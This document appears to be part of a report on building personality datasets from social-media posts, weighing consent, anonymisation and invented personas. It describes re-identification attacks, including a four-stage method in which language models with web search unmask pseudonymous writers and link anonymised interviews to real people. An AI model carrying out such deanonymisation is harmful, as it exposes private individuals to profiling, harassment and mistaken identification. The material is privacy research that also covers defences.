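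Olivier Toubia and colleagues built *Twin-2K-500* (2025) by asking 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions over four rounds, and released the dataset publicly. Each participant spent nearly two and a half hours answering. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a later series of 19 studies in which digital twins built from more than 500 answers per person gave responses that correlated with the real people's at only 0.20, and did only modestly better than a model that knew nothing about the individual. Asking permission gives a builder better grounds for using the data, but does not necessarily make the twin accurate.

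These two projects have no social-media posts, so they cannot replace a dataset like PANDORA for studying how people write when nobody is interviewing them. PagkataoKo is a closer match. Tighe, Acorda and colleagues describe in *Collection Methods and Data Characteristics of the PagkataoKo Dataset* how they gathered posts and Big Five scores from 3,128 Filipino users of Twitter and Instagram. Volunteers visited a website, read a consent form, allowed the program to read one or both of their accounts, and took a 44-question personality test. A university ethics office had cleared the study.

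The researchers did not pay volunteers, but showed those who finished their own personality results, which encouraged some to pass the invitation on. Word of mouth brought in only 362 people in about four months. Advertisements on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter brought in another 1,393 during October 2019, and more people joined before collection ended in February 2020. The finished dataset has nearly twice as many people with Big Five scores as PANDORA. All the scores come from the same questionnaire, so the researchers did not have to search comments for them.

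Consent also allows a dataset builder to collect less. For *Characterizing User Behavior and Information Propagation on a Social Multimedia Network* (2013), O'Donovan, Fournelle and colleagues had 1,327 American Facebook users take a Big Five questionnaire and authorise an app to read their activity. The app replaced every distinct word with a number, stored no images and gave the volunteers' friends random codes, but the researchers could still measure how varied a person's topics were. They also suggested that employers could use such analysis to spot staff who behave unlike their colleagues, but the volunteers' consent does not protect staff assessed this way.

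### Scale and skewed samples

The main practical objection to asking first is that it does not scale. PagkataoKo took about eight months to reach some 3,000 people, whereas SYNTHIA drew on posts from 650,000 accounts. myPersonality did attract millions of volunteers, but few dataset builders can count on such popularity. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about teenagers and AI companions, gives two reasons for not seeking consent: it was not practicable at the study's scale, and it would have meant contacting people, many of them minors, about sensitive things they had disclosed. Someone who posted about being lonely could be harmed by a stranger's unexpected message about the post.

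These researchers paraphrased quotations and published post identifiers, but they withheld their labels because a collection linking posts to emotional disclosures would make it easier to profile individual teenagers. A personality dataset consists of the same kind of link, between people's posts and a judgement about them. The argument for studying general patterns without asking people therefore gives little support to someone who labels each author and shares the result. If that person cannot ask 650,000 people, that may be a reason to label 3,000 who agree instead.

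Good evidence supports the other objection, that volunteers differ from everyone else. Survey respondents who were willing to share their Facebook and Twitter accounts held more positive views of COVID-19 measures than other respondents. Bruns (2026) notes in *How Representative Are Data Donations?* that studies in which users donate their data still have this kind of bias. PagkataoKo's sample is plainly skewed, with 76.1% women and 83% of participants aged 18 to 23.

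Payment can widen the pool of participants. In the first experiment in *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data*, with 1,250 Americans, offering money raised willingness by 12 to 25 percentage points over asking for a free donation. The offer was hypothetical, however, and money may attract a group that is unrepresentative in a different way. Quotas like Park and colleagues' can balance age or income, but not willingness to talk to an interviewer for two hours.

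Datasets built without consent also have skewed samples, and their builders know less about who is missing. A researcher who asks for consent can give everyone the personality questionnaire first, request their posts afterwards, and compare those who agree with those who refuse. Gaughan, Cernat and colleagues use this method in *Who consents to sharing their tweets with researchers?* to study selection bias in survey data linked to tweets. If the people who refuse are less agreeable, the researcher can give more weight to the less agreeable people who did share. This weighting can't correct for people who also ignored the questionnaire, or for differences that it didn't measure.

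## The case for removing names, and how far it protects people

Some builders would use public posts without asking, but only after removing anything that could identify the author. They argue that most of the harm a personality dataset can do depends on someone knowing whom a record describes. No employer can turn Joan down over a neuroticism score of 70, and no colleague can gossip about her brother's drinking, until somebody connects the record with her. If nobody can, her consent matters much less. The builder also avoids the expense of recruiting volunteers and the skew of a volunteer sample. The Common Rule and the APA's waiver both partly reflect this view.

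Some objections still apply to anonymous data, such as Zimmer's about dignity, and a program trained on nameless records can still score strangers. Joan also can't correct or withdraw her record if nobody can find it. A builder who keeps a list matching codes to usernames can delete her record when she asks, but the data are then only pseudonymised, and EU privacy law still treats them as personal data in that builder's hands. Many people would probably accept these drawbacks in return for a firm promise that nobody will trace them, though how firm the promise is depends on the method used to anonymise the data.

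### Deleting identifiers

The simplest method, used in SYNTHIA, is to delete names and contact details, usually with a program that recognises them in text. This guarantees only that the items the program caught are gone.

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) that removing names can do little to protect people. She estimated from 1990 census data that 87% of Americans probably had a combination of ZIP code, gender and date of birth that no one else shared. Some US states were passing on hospital records that contained such details but no names. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave the same three details next to each voter's name, so anyone could have matched the two lists to put names to hospital records. She used the term quasi-identifier for a set of details that together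 single a person out.

To identify the person behind a singled-out record, an attacker also needs a second source that links a name to the same details. Sweeney later tried this on volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who had shared their DNA data without their names. Schneier (2013) reports in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* that about 579 of the 1,130 volunteers Sweeney's team reviewed had given all three details, and that she named 241 of them, or 42%. The 87% figure may be too high. Golle repeated the calculation with the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63%.

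The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, argued in *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* that Sweeney's work was important but did not discredit de-identification. Her own estimates partly support this view. When she replaced the ZIP code with the county, the share of people with a unique combination of details fell from 87% to 18%, so a careful publisher can protect many people by making details coarser.

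That is much harder to do with comments. Joan's 600 comments contain far more than three details, and searching for any one sentence may lead to the original on Reddit, even if the builder replaced her name with a code. The labels can single people out too. In the public copy of PANDORA, anyone who knows a user's exact test results can use the trait scores to find that user's record.

### Hiding each person in a group

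k-anonymity, a standard that Sweeney proposed, turns coarsening into a rule. The publisher decides which details an outsider might know and blurs them until every combination in the dataset belongs to at least k records. With k = 5, Joan's age might become "30 to 34" and her job "health worker", so that at least four other records match hers on both. Somebody who knows only her age and job then has at most a one-in-five chance of picking the right record.

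The guarantee has gaps. If all five people scored high on neuroticism, the outsider learns that Joan did too, without finding her record. The guarantee also covers only the details the publisher thought of.

Removing names does not always stop people from being identified. In October 2006 the film-rental company Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to build a better recommendation program. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) calculated how much an outsider would need to know about a subscriber to find their record. Eight ratings and their dates were enough for 99% of records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks.

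They then compared the records with public ratings on IMDb, a film website. To respect the site's terms, they used only a few dozen IMDb users, and they found two strong matches. One person's full list of ratings let them guess his politics and religious views, which his public ratings had not revealed. The two matches prove that the method can work, but not how often it would.

k-anonymity doesn't work for such data, because any film could be the one an outsider happens to know about, and most subscribers had nobody similar in the dataset to hide behind. Years of comments are data of the same kind. To give Joan four companions with matching histories, a builder would have to delete nearly everything she wrote.

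Even a dataset with no text can reveal who people are. In *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009) used a record of who followed whom on Twitter to try to match its accounts to accounts on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. They started with 150 pairs of accounts known to belong together. For each unmatched Twitter account, a program counted how many of its contacts were already paired with contacts of each Flickr account. If one Flickr account stood out clearly, the program accepted the match and used it in later counts. SYNTHIA's published data also include the pattern of who follows whom.

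Narayanan and Shmatikov could check the result for about 27,000 people who used both sites. When they counted well-connected users more heavily, the program had matched 30.8% correctly and 12.1% wrongly, and left the rest unmatched. It used no names, words or personal details.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that holds whatever an outsider already knows. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006. It applies to the procedure that turns data into a published result, and it requires that procedure to add enough random noise that one person's record hardly affects what comes out. Formally, a randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

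P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the promise. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11, so Joan's data can make any result at most about 11% more likely. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the formal promise offers almost no protection.

Suppose a researcher wants to publish the average neuroticism of 10,000 users on a scale from 0 to 100. Changing one person's score can move the average by at most 0.01 points. To reach a differential privacy level of ε = 0.1, the researcher adds random noise, typically about 0.1 points, which masks any one person's effect on the average and barely alters the finding. Jukić and colleagues could have published their group results this way with little loss of accuracy.

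The method suits a dataset of individual people's posts much less well, because each record is supposed to show what one person is like. Some researchers have adapted it by replacing words at random. Their guarantee covers each word separately and weakens as the number of words from one person grows.

Differential privacy also can't stop a reader from applying a general finding to Joan. If the published averages show that night-shift workers are more anxious, a reader may guess that she is anxious whether or not her data were included.

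### Matching people with language models

Pseudonymous writers used to be safe mainly because tracing them took an investigator hours of work. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, showed that language models can do much of that work cheaply. Their method has four stages:

- **Extract:** a model reads a person's posts and summarises the details that could identify them, such as city, job and hobbies.
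- **Search:** a program converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers, and finds the closest candidates among thousands.
- **Reason:** a model compares the closest candidates in detail and picks the likeliest one, or none.
- **Calibrate:** the attacker ranks the proposed matches by confidence and keeps only those above a cut-off.

The cut-off sets the balance between precision, the share of the attacker's guesses that are right, and recall, the share of all targets that the attacker correctly finds. An attacker who uses a stricter cut-off makes fewer wrong guesses but misses more people.

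In one experiment, Lermen and colleagues took 987 people's LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They had removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts. For comparison, they adapted the Netflix method to a fixed list of 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
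|---|---|---|
| Netflix method, adapted | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Most of the gain at 99% precision came from the model comparing candidates more closely. Finding similar people is fairly easy, but an attacker who wants to be sure has to pick the right person from several similar candidates.

In a separate experiment, the researchers gave edited summaries of 338 Hacker News users to a model with web search and asked it who each person was. It correctly named 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

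### What the figures mean for 10,000 people

Suppose an attacker wants to use 10,000 LinkedIn profiles to find each person's Hacker News account, and the four-stage method works as well as it did in the test.

At 45.1% recall, the attacker finds 4,510 of the 10,000 people. Since 99% of the guesses are correct, the attacker makes about 4,556 guesses, of which about 46 are wrong. The remaining 5,444 or so people get no guess at all. The adapted Netflix method would have found about 10 people.

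With a looser cut-off that gives 90% precision, the attacker correctly identifies 5,420 people but makes about 602 wrong guesses. That is 910 more correct matches than with the stricter cut-off, and 556 more mistakes. Each mistake can also harm someone, because it ties a real person to a stranger's comments. If an attacker wrongly decided that Joan's account belonged to another nurse, that nurse's colleagues might believe that her brother drinks.

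The result also varies between tests. When Lermen and colleagues tested the method with different numbers of candidates, recall at 99% precision was 33.0% with 89,000 accounts, not 45.1%. At that rate, the attacker would find 3,300 of the 10,000 and make about 33 wrong guesses.

### Why this is an upper estimate

The Hacker News users in the test had all linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their accounts. The researchers needed these links to check the answers, but people who publish them aren't trying to hide and may write more freely about their employers and projects. Hacker News discussions are also often about work, which LinkedIn profiles describe. When the researchers tried their web-search method on 36 people from a Reddit forum about software careers, it correctly identified only 9.

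People who write more are also easier to identify. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' film comments between two sets of forums and tried to match the halves. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Builders of personality datasets tend to drop people who post little, so the people who remain are probably easier to identify.

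The other reason is that every target in the LinkedIn test had an account to find. An attacker can't usually count on that, since most people don't use Hacker News, and any guess about someone without an account is wrong. Lermen and colleagues express the effect on precision as

precision = πR ÷ (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of targets who have a match, R is recall, W is the share of matchable people for whom the attacker picks the wrong account, and F is the share of unmatchable people for whom the attacker picks any account. In the test, π was 1, so F had no effect. Suppose instead that only 1,000 of the 10,000 people have an account and that the attacker makes a guess for 2% of the rest. The attacker then finds 451 people, makes about 5 wrong guesses among the matchable and 180 among the others, and precision falls from 99% to about 71%.

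An attacker can reduce false matches by accepting only the surest ones. To test this, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories into two parts at least a year apart and tried to match them. They estimate that if only one target in 10,000 had a match, simpler versions of the method could still find about 9% of matchable users, with 90% of accepted matches correct. Such estimates vary a lot when matches are so rare, and two parts of one account probably resemble each other more than two separate accounts would.

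In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI company could link anonymous chatbot conversations to customers whose earlier conversations it had on file. They included some people who were not on file and so had no correct match. With a cut-off that wrongly accepted 10% of those people, they linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 programmers who used AI coding tools. Among several hundred or more ordinary chatbot users, the figure was at most about 10%. The risk therefore varies widely, and it is highest for people whose writing keeps returning to the same specialised projects.

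The danger could be greater than these tests suggest, for two reasons. Lermen and colleagues used models available around the start of 2026, and stronger ones have come out since, but copies of a dataset that people have already downloaded can't be updated to protect against them. Many attackers will also have a suspect in mind. Recall at 90% precision rose from 55.2% to 68.3% when the number of candidates fell from 89,000 to 1,000, and a jealous former partner who wonders whether an account is Joan's has only one candidate to check.

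### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which professionals, 125 of them scientists, described how they used AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details, so researchers could use the interviews to test anonymisation on people whose names they did not know.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a model with web search to look for published work that 24 scientists had discussed in interviews. The model found publications for six of them, including some theses, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists and judged that they got nine right and two wrong.

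In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) ran searches on all 1,250 interviews and counted a match only if repeated attempts kept leading to the same person. They matched 43 participants, or 3.4%, with a higher rate among scientists than in the general workforce. Nobody outside Anthropic can check these matches against the participants' real names, so the figures depend on the researchers' judgement.

When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had told the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, and someone who relied on that could fairly have expected more protection.

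### Rewriting the text

A dataset builder can also have a language model rewrite posts to reveal less about their authors. In a method by Robin Staab and colleagues, a model guesses personal details such as the author's age, job and location, then rewrites the text to make them harder to guess. These steps repeat until the guesses fail or the program reaches a limit. The method offers no formal guarantee of privacy, since it shows only that one model failed to guess the details on its list.

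*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) presents AURA, a method that uses web search to find unusual details that might identify a person, then rewrites only the passages that contain them. The researchers compared it with other methods on 53 Anthropic interviews that an earlier attack had linked to a person or a small group. Three models with web search then tried to identify the interviewees again. The researchers also measured how much useful content survived by checking whether a reader could still connect facts about each interviewee with what that person had said.

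| Method | Interviews re-identified, out of 53 | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting names with a standard program | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a model with a short instruction | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Staab and colleagues' repeated rewriting | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with details chosen for each person | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
| Random word replacement, ε = 10 per word | 0 | 0.0% |
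| Random word replacement, ε = 140 per word | 4 to 10 | 59.3% |

Deleting names left almost all of the text intact, including the details the attackers needed. Random replacement at ε = 10 protected everyone, but it destroyed the text. AURA did much better than either, but Li and colleagues do not promise it will withstand stronger models, and they advise builders to tell participants about the remaining risk.

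Wen and Li tested defences on made-up interviews, so they knew whom each one described. They generated 822 interviews from public facts about people who had given their identity on a Reddit question-and-answer forum, and the best models named about 48% of those people. They then took 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the person and deleted the names that a standard program could find. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Some models also identified 15% to 28% of all 822 people without searching the web, apparently from what they had learned in training, so limiting access to search would not protect everyone.

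Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the models' average success on the 143 interviews from 75.1% to 34.2%. But it makes the data less accurate, and some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and found the right person anyway. False details may also lead an attacker to the wrong person. When the right person had appeared in the search results and the model still chose wrongly, 81.6% of the answers named another specific individual.

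Rewriting protects people less when an attacker already has other writing by them. Pham and colleagues tried several rewriting tools on the chatbot conversations, including one that removes identifying details, emoji, unusual capitals and catchphrases, and found that they made almost no difference to how many people could be linked. The topics people kept returning to may have been enough to link them. With a personality dataset, an attacker is more likely than not to have other writing by the same person, because the original posts are usually still online.

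Rewriting may also remove what a personality researcher wants to study. A fondness for emoji or a pet phrase could help identify Joan, but it could also be a sign of extraversion. Li and colleagues checked whether AURA preserved facts and themes, but not whether the rewritten text still gave a fair picture of the writer's personality.

A dataset builder can avoid much of this risk by keeping the posts private and publishing only noisy averages, or by letting approved researchers run analyses without downloading the text. The researchers who carried out these attacks also withheld some of their own material. Lermen and colleagues released neither their matching code nor their processed profiles. Wen and Li withheld their 822 interviews because the people in them are real, although a model wrote every word.

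## The case for inventing people instead

Since removing Joan's name may not hide her, a builder could leave her out and fill the dataset with people who don't exist. A program draws their ages, jobs and home regions from population statistics, or a language model makes them up from its general knowledge. Supporters argue that such profiles describe no real person, so builders don't need consent and can share them freely. An attacker has no author to trace and no original comments to search for. NVIDIA promises "No real names. No re-identification risk" for its *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025), a set of invented Americans offered for research and commercial use.

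Inventing people could also avoid the skewed samples of other methods. Volunteers may be unusually agreeable, and Reddit users who announce a personality type are mostly introverts, but a program can generate as many disagreeable extraverts as the builder wants. Inventing people also costs far less than interviewing real people for two hours each.

### Starting from census tables

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas collection contains about 53 million simulated profiles for seven countries. That total seems to count descriptions rather than people, since the US set has 6 million profiles of only 1 million invented people. NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* explains how the company makes them, starting with personality.

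A program draws a score for each Big Five trait from a bell curve with an average of 50, where about two thirds of scores fall between 40 and 60. It turns each score into one of five labels, so 72 for conscientiousness becomes "very high" and 41 for extraversion becomes "low". Each label has a stock description. Someone with very low openness, for example, "strongly prefers routine and the familiar". A language model later writes the profile from these descriptions rather than the numbers.

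The program next draws the person's age, sex, education, occupation, marital status and location. If it drew each one separately, it might produce a three-year-old surgeon with a 30-year marriage, to use NVIDIA's example. The company therefore uses a probabilistic graphical model, a network in which the odds of one attribute, such as being a nurse, depend on others, such as age, sex and education. The odds come from census tables and other public statistics, which count people without describing any individual.

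A language model then reads the record, which includes a name, and writes about the person's cultural background, skills, career goals and hobbies. In a second pass, it turns this material into a one-sentence summary, a longer portrait, and seven descriptions covering work, money, health, sport, the arts, travel and food. The result could describe a conscientious 31-year-old nurse who keeps bees, even though the builder never collected any of Joan's comments.

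### Starting from text

Other persona datasets start from text instead of statistics. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, showed a language model passages from the web and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. For a guideline on giving injections to children, the model described a paediatric nurse. To reach people who seldom appear online, such as children and beggars, the researchers then asked the model, in six rounds, who was close to each person it had described. For the nurse, it described a child with a chronic illness.

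After removing near-duplicates, Ge and colleagues had 1,015,863,523 profiles, usually one or two sentences long. They call the collection Persona Hub and use it mainly to add variety to training data. A model asked for a maths problem might write about fuel if given a removal driver's profile, or about reaction rates if given a chemist's.

Persona Hub's profiles are very short. In *DEEPPERSONA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) set out to make longer ones. They used a language model to pick out about 62,000 exchanges from chatbot conversations in which users had revealed something personal, and to sort the kinds of information into a tree with 8,496 entries. One branch runs from lifestyle to food preferences to veganism.

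Wang and colleagues' program starts each invented person with an age, gender, occupation and location from fixed tables. The language model then generates values that suit these details, writes up to three short life stories and derives hobbies from the stories. Next, the program moves through the attribute tree, choosing attributes for the model to fill in one at a time so that each fits the profile so far. By one model's count, the finished profiles had about 51 attributes each, compared with about four in Persona Hub. Wang and colleagues call their system "privacy-free", evidently meaning free of privacy problems.

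### Real people behind invented profiles

The privacy objections to inventing people are that language models learned from real people's writing and that an invented profile can match a living person by chance. The main accuracy objection is that generated populations differ from real ones.

A language model can write about nurses partly because it was trained on what nurses wrote about themselves, and nobody asked most of them for permission. A dataset builder who refuses to collect a nurse's comments but uses such a model to invent profiles still depends on text taken without consent. Anyone who opposes this kind of training, as most people in Loakman and Lin's survey did, also has a reason to reject the profiles the model writes.

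The effect on Joan's privacy is much smaller. Ge and colleagues estimate the public web text used to train language models at about 100 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and her 600 comments would be a tiny share of that. A model asked for a typical nurse will normally combine patterns from many people's writing. But models do memorise some passages. *ProfileFoundry* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) cites earlier work in which attackers extracted personal details word for word from a model's training text.

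Persona Hub is more closely tied to individuals because many of its profiles begin with a single passage. If that passage were Joan's comment about her brother, the model might describe a nurse with an alcoholic brother, which comes close to building a profile from one person's posts. Most of the examples Ge and colleagues print are too general to identify anyone, but one describes a retired linguistics professor and gives the full name of someone the professor studied with, presumably taken from the web page. On the data's download page, Tencent AI Lab (*Persona Hub*, 2024) tells users to take care to prevent privacy violations.

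Some collections of simulated profiles also use real people's data. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MatrAIx*, built 8.3 billion records, roughly one for every person alive, and released about a million of them. They sampled 400,000 of those from statistics and derived the other 599,847 from sources about real people, including Wikipedia biographies, Amazon review histories and survey answers.

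The MatrAIx researchers disclose this mixture. They removed names and contact details and kept only the attributes they had extracted. But six in ten of the released records describe real people, so the argument that the data describe nobody does not apply to them. These people have only the protection that removing names gives, and an Amazon review history is much like the film ratings that let Narayanan and Shmatikov identify people in the Netflix data. Reducing the reviews to broad attributes makes this kind of matching harder, though a well-known person's biography may remain recognisable.

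### Matches by chance

NVIDIA's promise of "no real names" can't be literally true. *Nemotron Personas (en_US)* (2025) describes a fuller version of the company's US dataset, in which the names come from published research on the names Americans have. Each record gives a first and last name, age, occupation, city and postcode, and describes the person's health. NVIDIA makes a more modest claim there, that any similarity to actual people is "purely coincidental".

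An invented record that happens to match a real person reveals nothing about her, because the program had no information about her. The record can still harm her if someone believes it describes her. If one record in a thousand shared its name, age and town with a living person, a million records would contain a thousand such matches, and some would attach an invented illness to a real person's name.

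Researchers can check whether invented people match real ones. In *Privasis*, Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested people described in a set of 1.4 million invented documents, such as medical notes and bank letters. They had an AI research tool search for 100 of these people. It returned possible matches for 15, eight of them with exactly the same name, and reported three exact matches. The researchers checked the matches by hand and rejected them all because details such as age, nationality or contact information did not fit. A second model with web search examined 1,000 profiles and judged none to be real.

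Such a search can find only people who appear online under their own name. Selvam and Ghosh instead compared 100,000 invented adults with about 684,000 well-known people in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and found 342 possible matches on name plus birth year or birth city. Their filter wrongly reports a match in about one lookup in 10,000, which would explain only about 20 of these. The rest were probably real coincidences, though a shared name and birth year is far from a full match.

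An early version of the program gave the invented people ordinary email addresses, with a first and last name at a common provider. Some of these patterns matched addresses in lists of hacked accounts, although nobody had copied them. The released profiles use a web domain reserved for examples, where no real person can have an address.

Selvam and Ghosh acknowledge that they cannot check for matches with people who aren't well known. That would require a register of everyone, and building one would itself threaten privacy. They describe their checks as a screen for coincidences, not a privacy guarantee.

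Publishers can also clearly label the people as fictional, as NVIDIA does in its dataset's description. But none of the fields that NVIDIA lists for each record marks the person as invented, so a record copied into a spreadsheet or a web page loses the label. Selvam and Ghosh ask users to keep the label with any text they create from a profile, and not to use the invented names, phone numbers or addresses to contact real people or make decisions about them.

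### How generated populations differ from real ones

The best-known test of whether invented populations resemble real ones is by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*. They used six openly available language models to generate about a million profiles of Americans, starting with 1,000 people per state drawn from census data. They then compared four kinds of profile, each giving the model more freedom:

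| Kind of profile | What the language model added |
|---|---|
| Census only | Nothing beyond the person's age, sex, race and state |
| Fixed categories | Details such as income, education and occupation, chosen from set lists |
| Open answers | Details such as political affiliation and leisure interests, in its own words |
| Free description | A portrait of the person with no set structure |

A model then received each profile and answered multiple-choice questions as that person, including questions about their vote in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 US presidential elections. The researchers compared the simulated votes with the real results.

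The census-only profiles came closest to the actual election results. The more a model wrote about the invented people, the more Democratic their votes became. In one 2024 run, where Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the profiles and cast the votes, the free-form descriptions produced a Democratic win in every state. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, even though the models had presumably learned those results in training. It also appeared when one model wrote the profiles and another voted. The researchers found one exception, Yi-34B, which leaned strongly to the right.

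The drift extended beyond elections. As the model added more detail, the invented people increasingly preferred an expensive environmentally friendly car to a cheap ordinary one, a humanities degree to a scientific one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li, Chen and colleagues had no answers from real people to these questions, so they could show that the invented detail changed the answers but not which answers were wrong. They had real people's answers to 500 questions from national opinion surveys, and how closely the invented people's answers matched those again varied with the kind of profile, more on some topics than on others.

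The more freely a model wrote the profiles, the more positive its descriptions became. Words such as "love", "proud" and "community" were common, while hardship was largely absent. Someone like Joan, who works night shifts and has a brother who drinks, would seldom appear. The researchers think this optimism helps to explain the skewed answers, but they did not test this, for example by adding difficulties to the same profiles.

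These models are well behind those of late 2026, but research published this year still treats the problem as unsolved. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) cites the drift and evidence that models exaggerate the stereotypical features of social groups. *The Personality Trap* (2026), which examines bias in generated populations, notes that models have difficulty representing minorities and poorly handle people with unusual combinations of traits.

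According to research reviewed in *Population Fidelity* (2026), models often match a population's average answer but lose much of the variation between people, including the links between their opinions and backgrounds. The errors also differ by model and topic, so a builder cannot correct them with one adjustment.

Lost variation is especially damaging in a personality dataset, whose purpose is to show how people differ. Another limitation is that NVIDIA's method sets trait scores at random and then has a model write a life to fit them. A program trained on the result would learn how a language model portrays conscientious people, which may not be how they live or write. PANDORA has many faults, but its comments and test scores at least come from the same real people.

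Accuracy matters less for some uses. NVIDIA uses the profiles to vary the training data for its own models, for instance by having one model play a user with a particular background while another is trained to help. A skewed set of users may still provide useful variety. But NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* (2025) also suggests that banks could use the profiles to audit how their loan models treat rural applicants. If a language model made the invented applicants better off than real ones, the audit could miss problems that real applicants face.

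### Calibration to real data

Builders can reduce the skew by calibrating their invented populations, which means adjusting them until they match census or survey figures. Wang and colleagues did a simple form of this by using fixed tables for age and occupation. On the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, the gap between their invented citizens' answers and real people's was 31.7% smaller than it was for the simulated citizens they used for comparison. On a Big Five test, the gap was 17% smaller, so most of it remained in both cases.

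Adding detail can also improve profiles. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, also had a model expand outlines drawn from census data, and gave each invented person a Big Five test. Average trait scores change with age in similar ways in different countries, so they compared the age curves of their invented population with those from human surveys. The invented population's curves came closer to the human ones as the profiles became more detailed and realistic.

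This does not necessarily contradict Li, Chen and colleagues, because extra detail could help a model play a more consistent individual while still pushing a whole population's politics in one direction. Bai and colleagues also used a deliberately lenient comparison. They avoided the standard statistical checks on personality tests because they thought current models were too far from human results for these checks to show progress. Their finding is evidence that the profiles improved, but not that they matched people.

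Calibration also works only for attributes that somebody has measured. Selvam and Ghosh compared their invented population with official figures for age, education and marital status in five countries. They aimed to keep the largest mismatch on each attribute to an average of 7 percentage points, but the average was between 7.4 and 8.9, depending on the country. They did not check whether the combinations of attributes were realistic.

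Combinations of attributes are harder to get right because census publications often give totals for one attribute at a time. NVIDIA assumes, for example, that occupation does not depend on postcode once age, sex and education are known. Its program is therefore as likely to make a man in Kansas a fisherman as a man of the same age and education on the coast of Maine.

The gap in the statistics is wider for personality, since censuses don't measure how anxious people are. Li, Chen and colleagues call for a large public collection of realistic profiles that builders could use for calibration, and note that creating one would raise its own privacy problems. To invent a population with realistic personalities, builders need measurements from real people, and the most direct way to get them is to ask people for them.

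## Whether a trait inferred from public posts is public too

Dataset builders can try to infer people's personality from their posts instead of asking them. For example, a model might compute a neuroticism score of 70 from Joan's public comments. She published the comments but not the score. People who would use public posts freely usually treat the score as public, because it was computed entirely from public information. People who would ask for consent first see it as new information that Joan has not released.

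### Reading what is there, or making something new

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1975 that someone who leaves a private picture where others will see it, even by accident, has waived the right to keep it private. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, point out that her argument also seems to cover whatever a viewer works out from the picture, such as which school the owner went to or how happy she was there.

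Mainz (2022) argues in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* that anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anybody's right to privacy. In one of his examples, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, without realising that this reveals kidney failure. Tom infers this at once, and Mainz thinks he has not violated Smith's rights. If Tom obtained every premise fairly and reasoned correctly, it is hard to say at which step he did wrong. Mainz adds that if the inference did violate Smith's rights, merely having a thought could violate someone's rights.

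This principle applies only to the inference itself. It does not excuse a dataset builder who got the posts by deception, and someone who accepts it can still object if an employer uses Joan's score to turn her down for a job.

Rumbold and Wilson reply to Thomson that people can waive a right only on purpose. They imagine Annabel, an actress who posts her DNA online to encourage donations to research, unaware that an expert can see a rare disorder in it. They argue that a researcher who spots the disorder and tells the newspapers violates her right to privacy, because she meant to publish her genetic code and not a diagnosis.

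In 2014, the British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, an app that scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress. It did not tell the people who had written the tweets. Samaritans said that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. After protests, it took the app offline nine days after the launch and did not bring it back.

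The trouble with this view is that people draw conclusions about each other all the time. Rumbold and Wilson accept that you infringe your sister's privacy if you deliberately work out that she has lost her job, knowing she wants to hide it. But they exempt conclusions that nobody could help drawing, and facts we have no reason to think the person wants to hide, such as their eye colour. They also allow that a good enough reason can justify an infringement.

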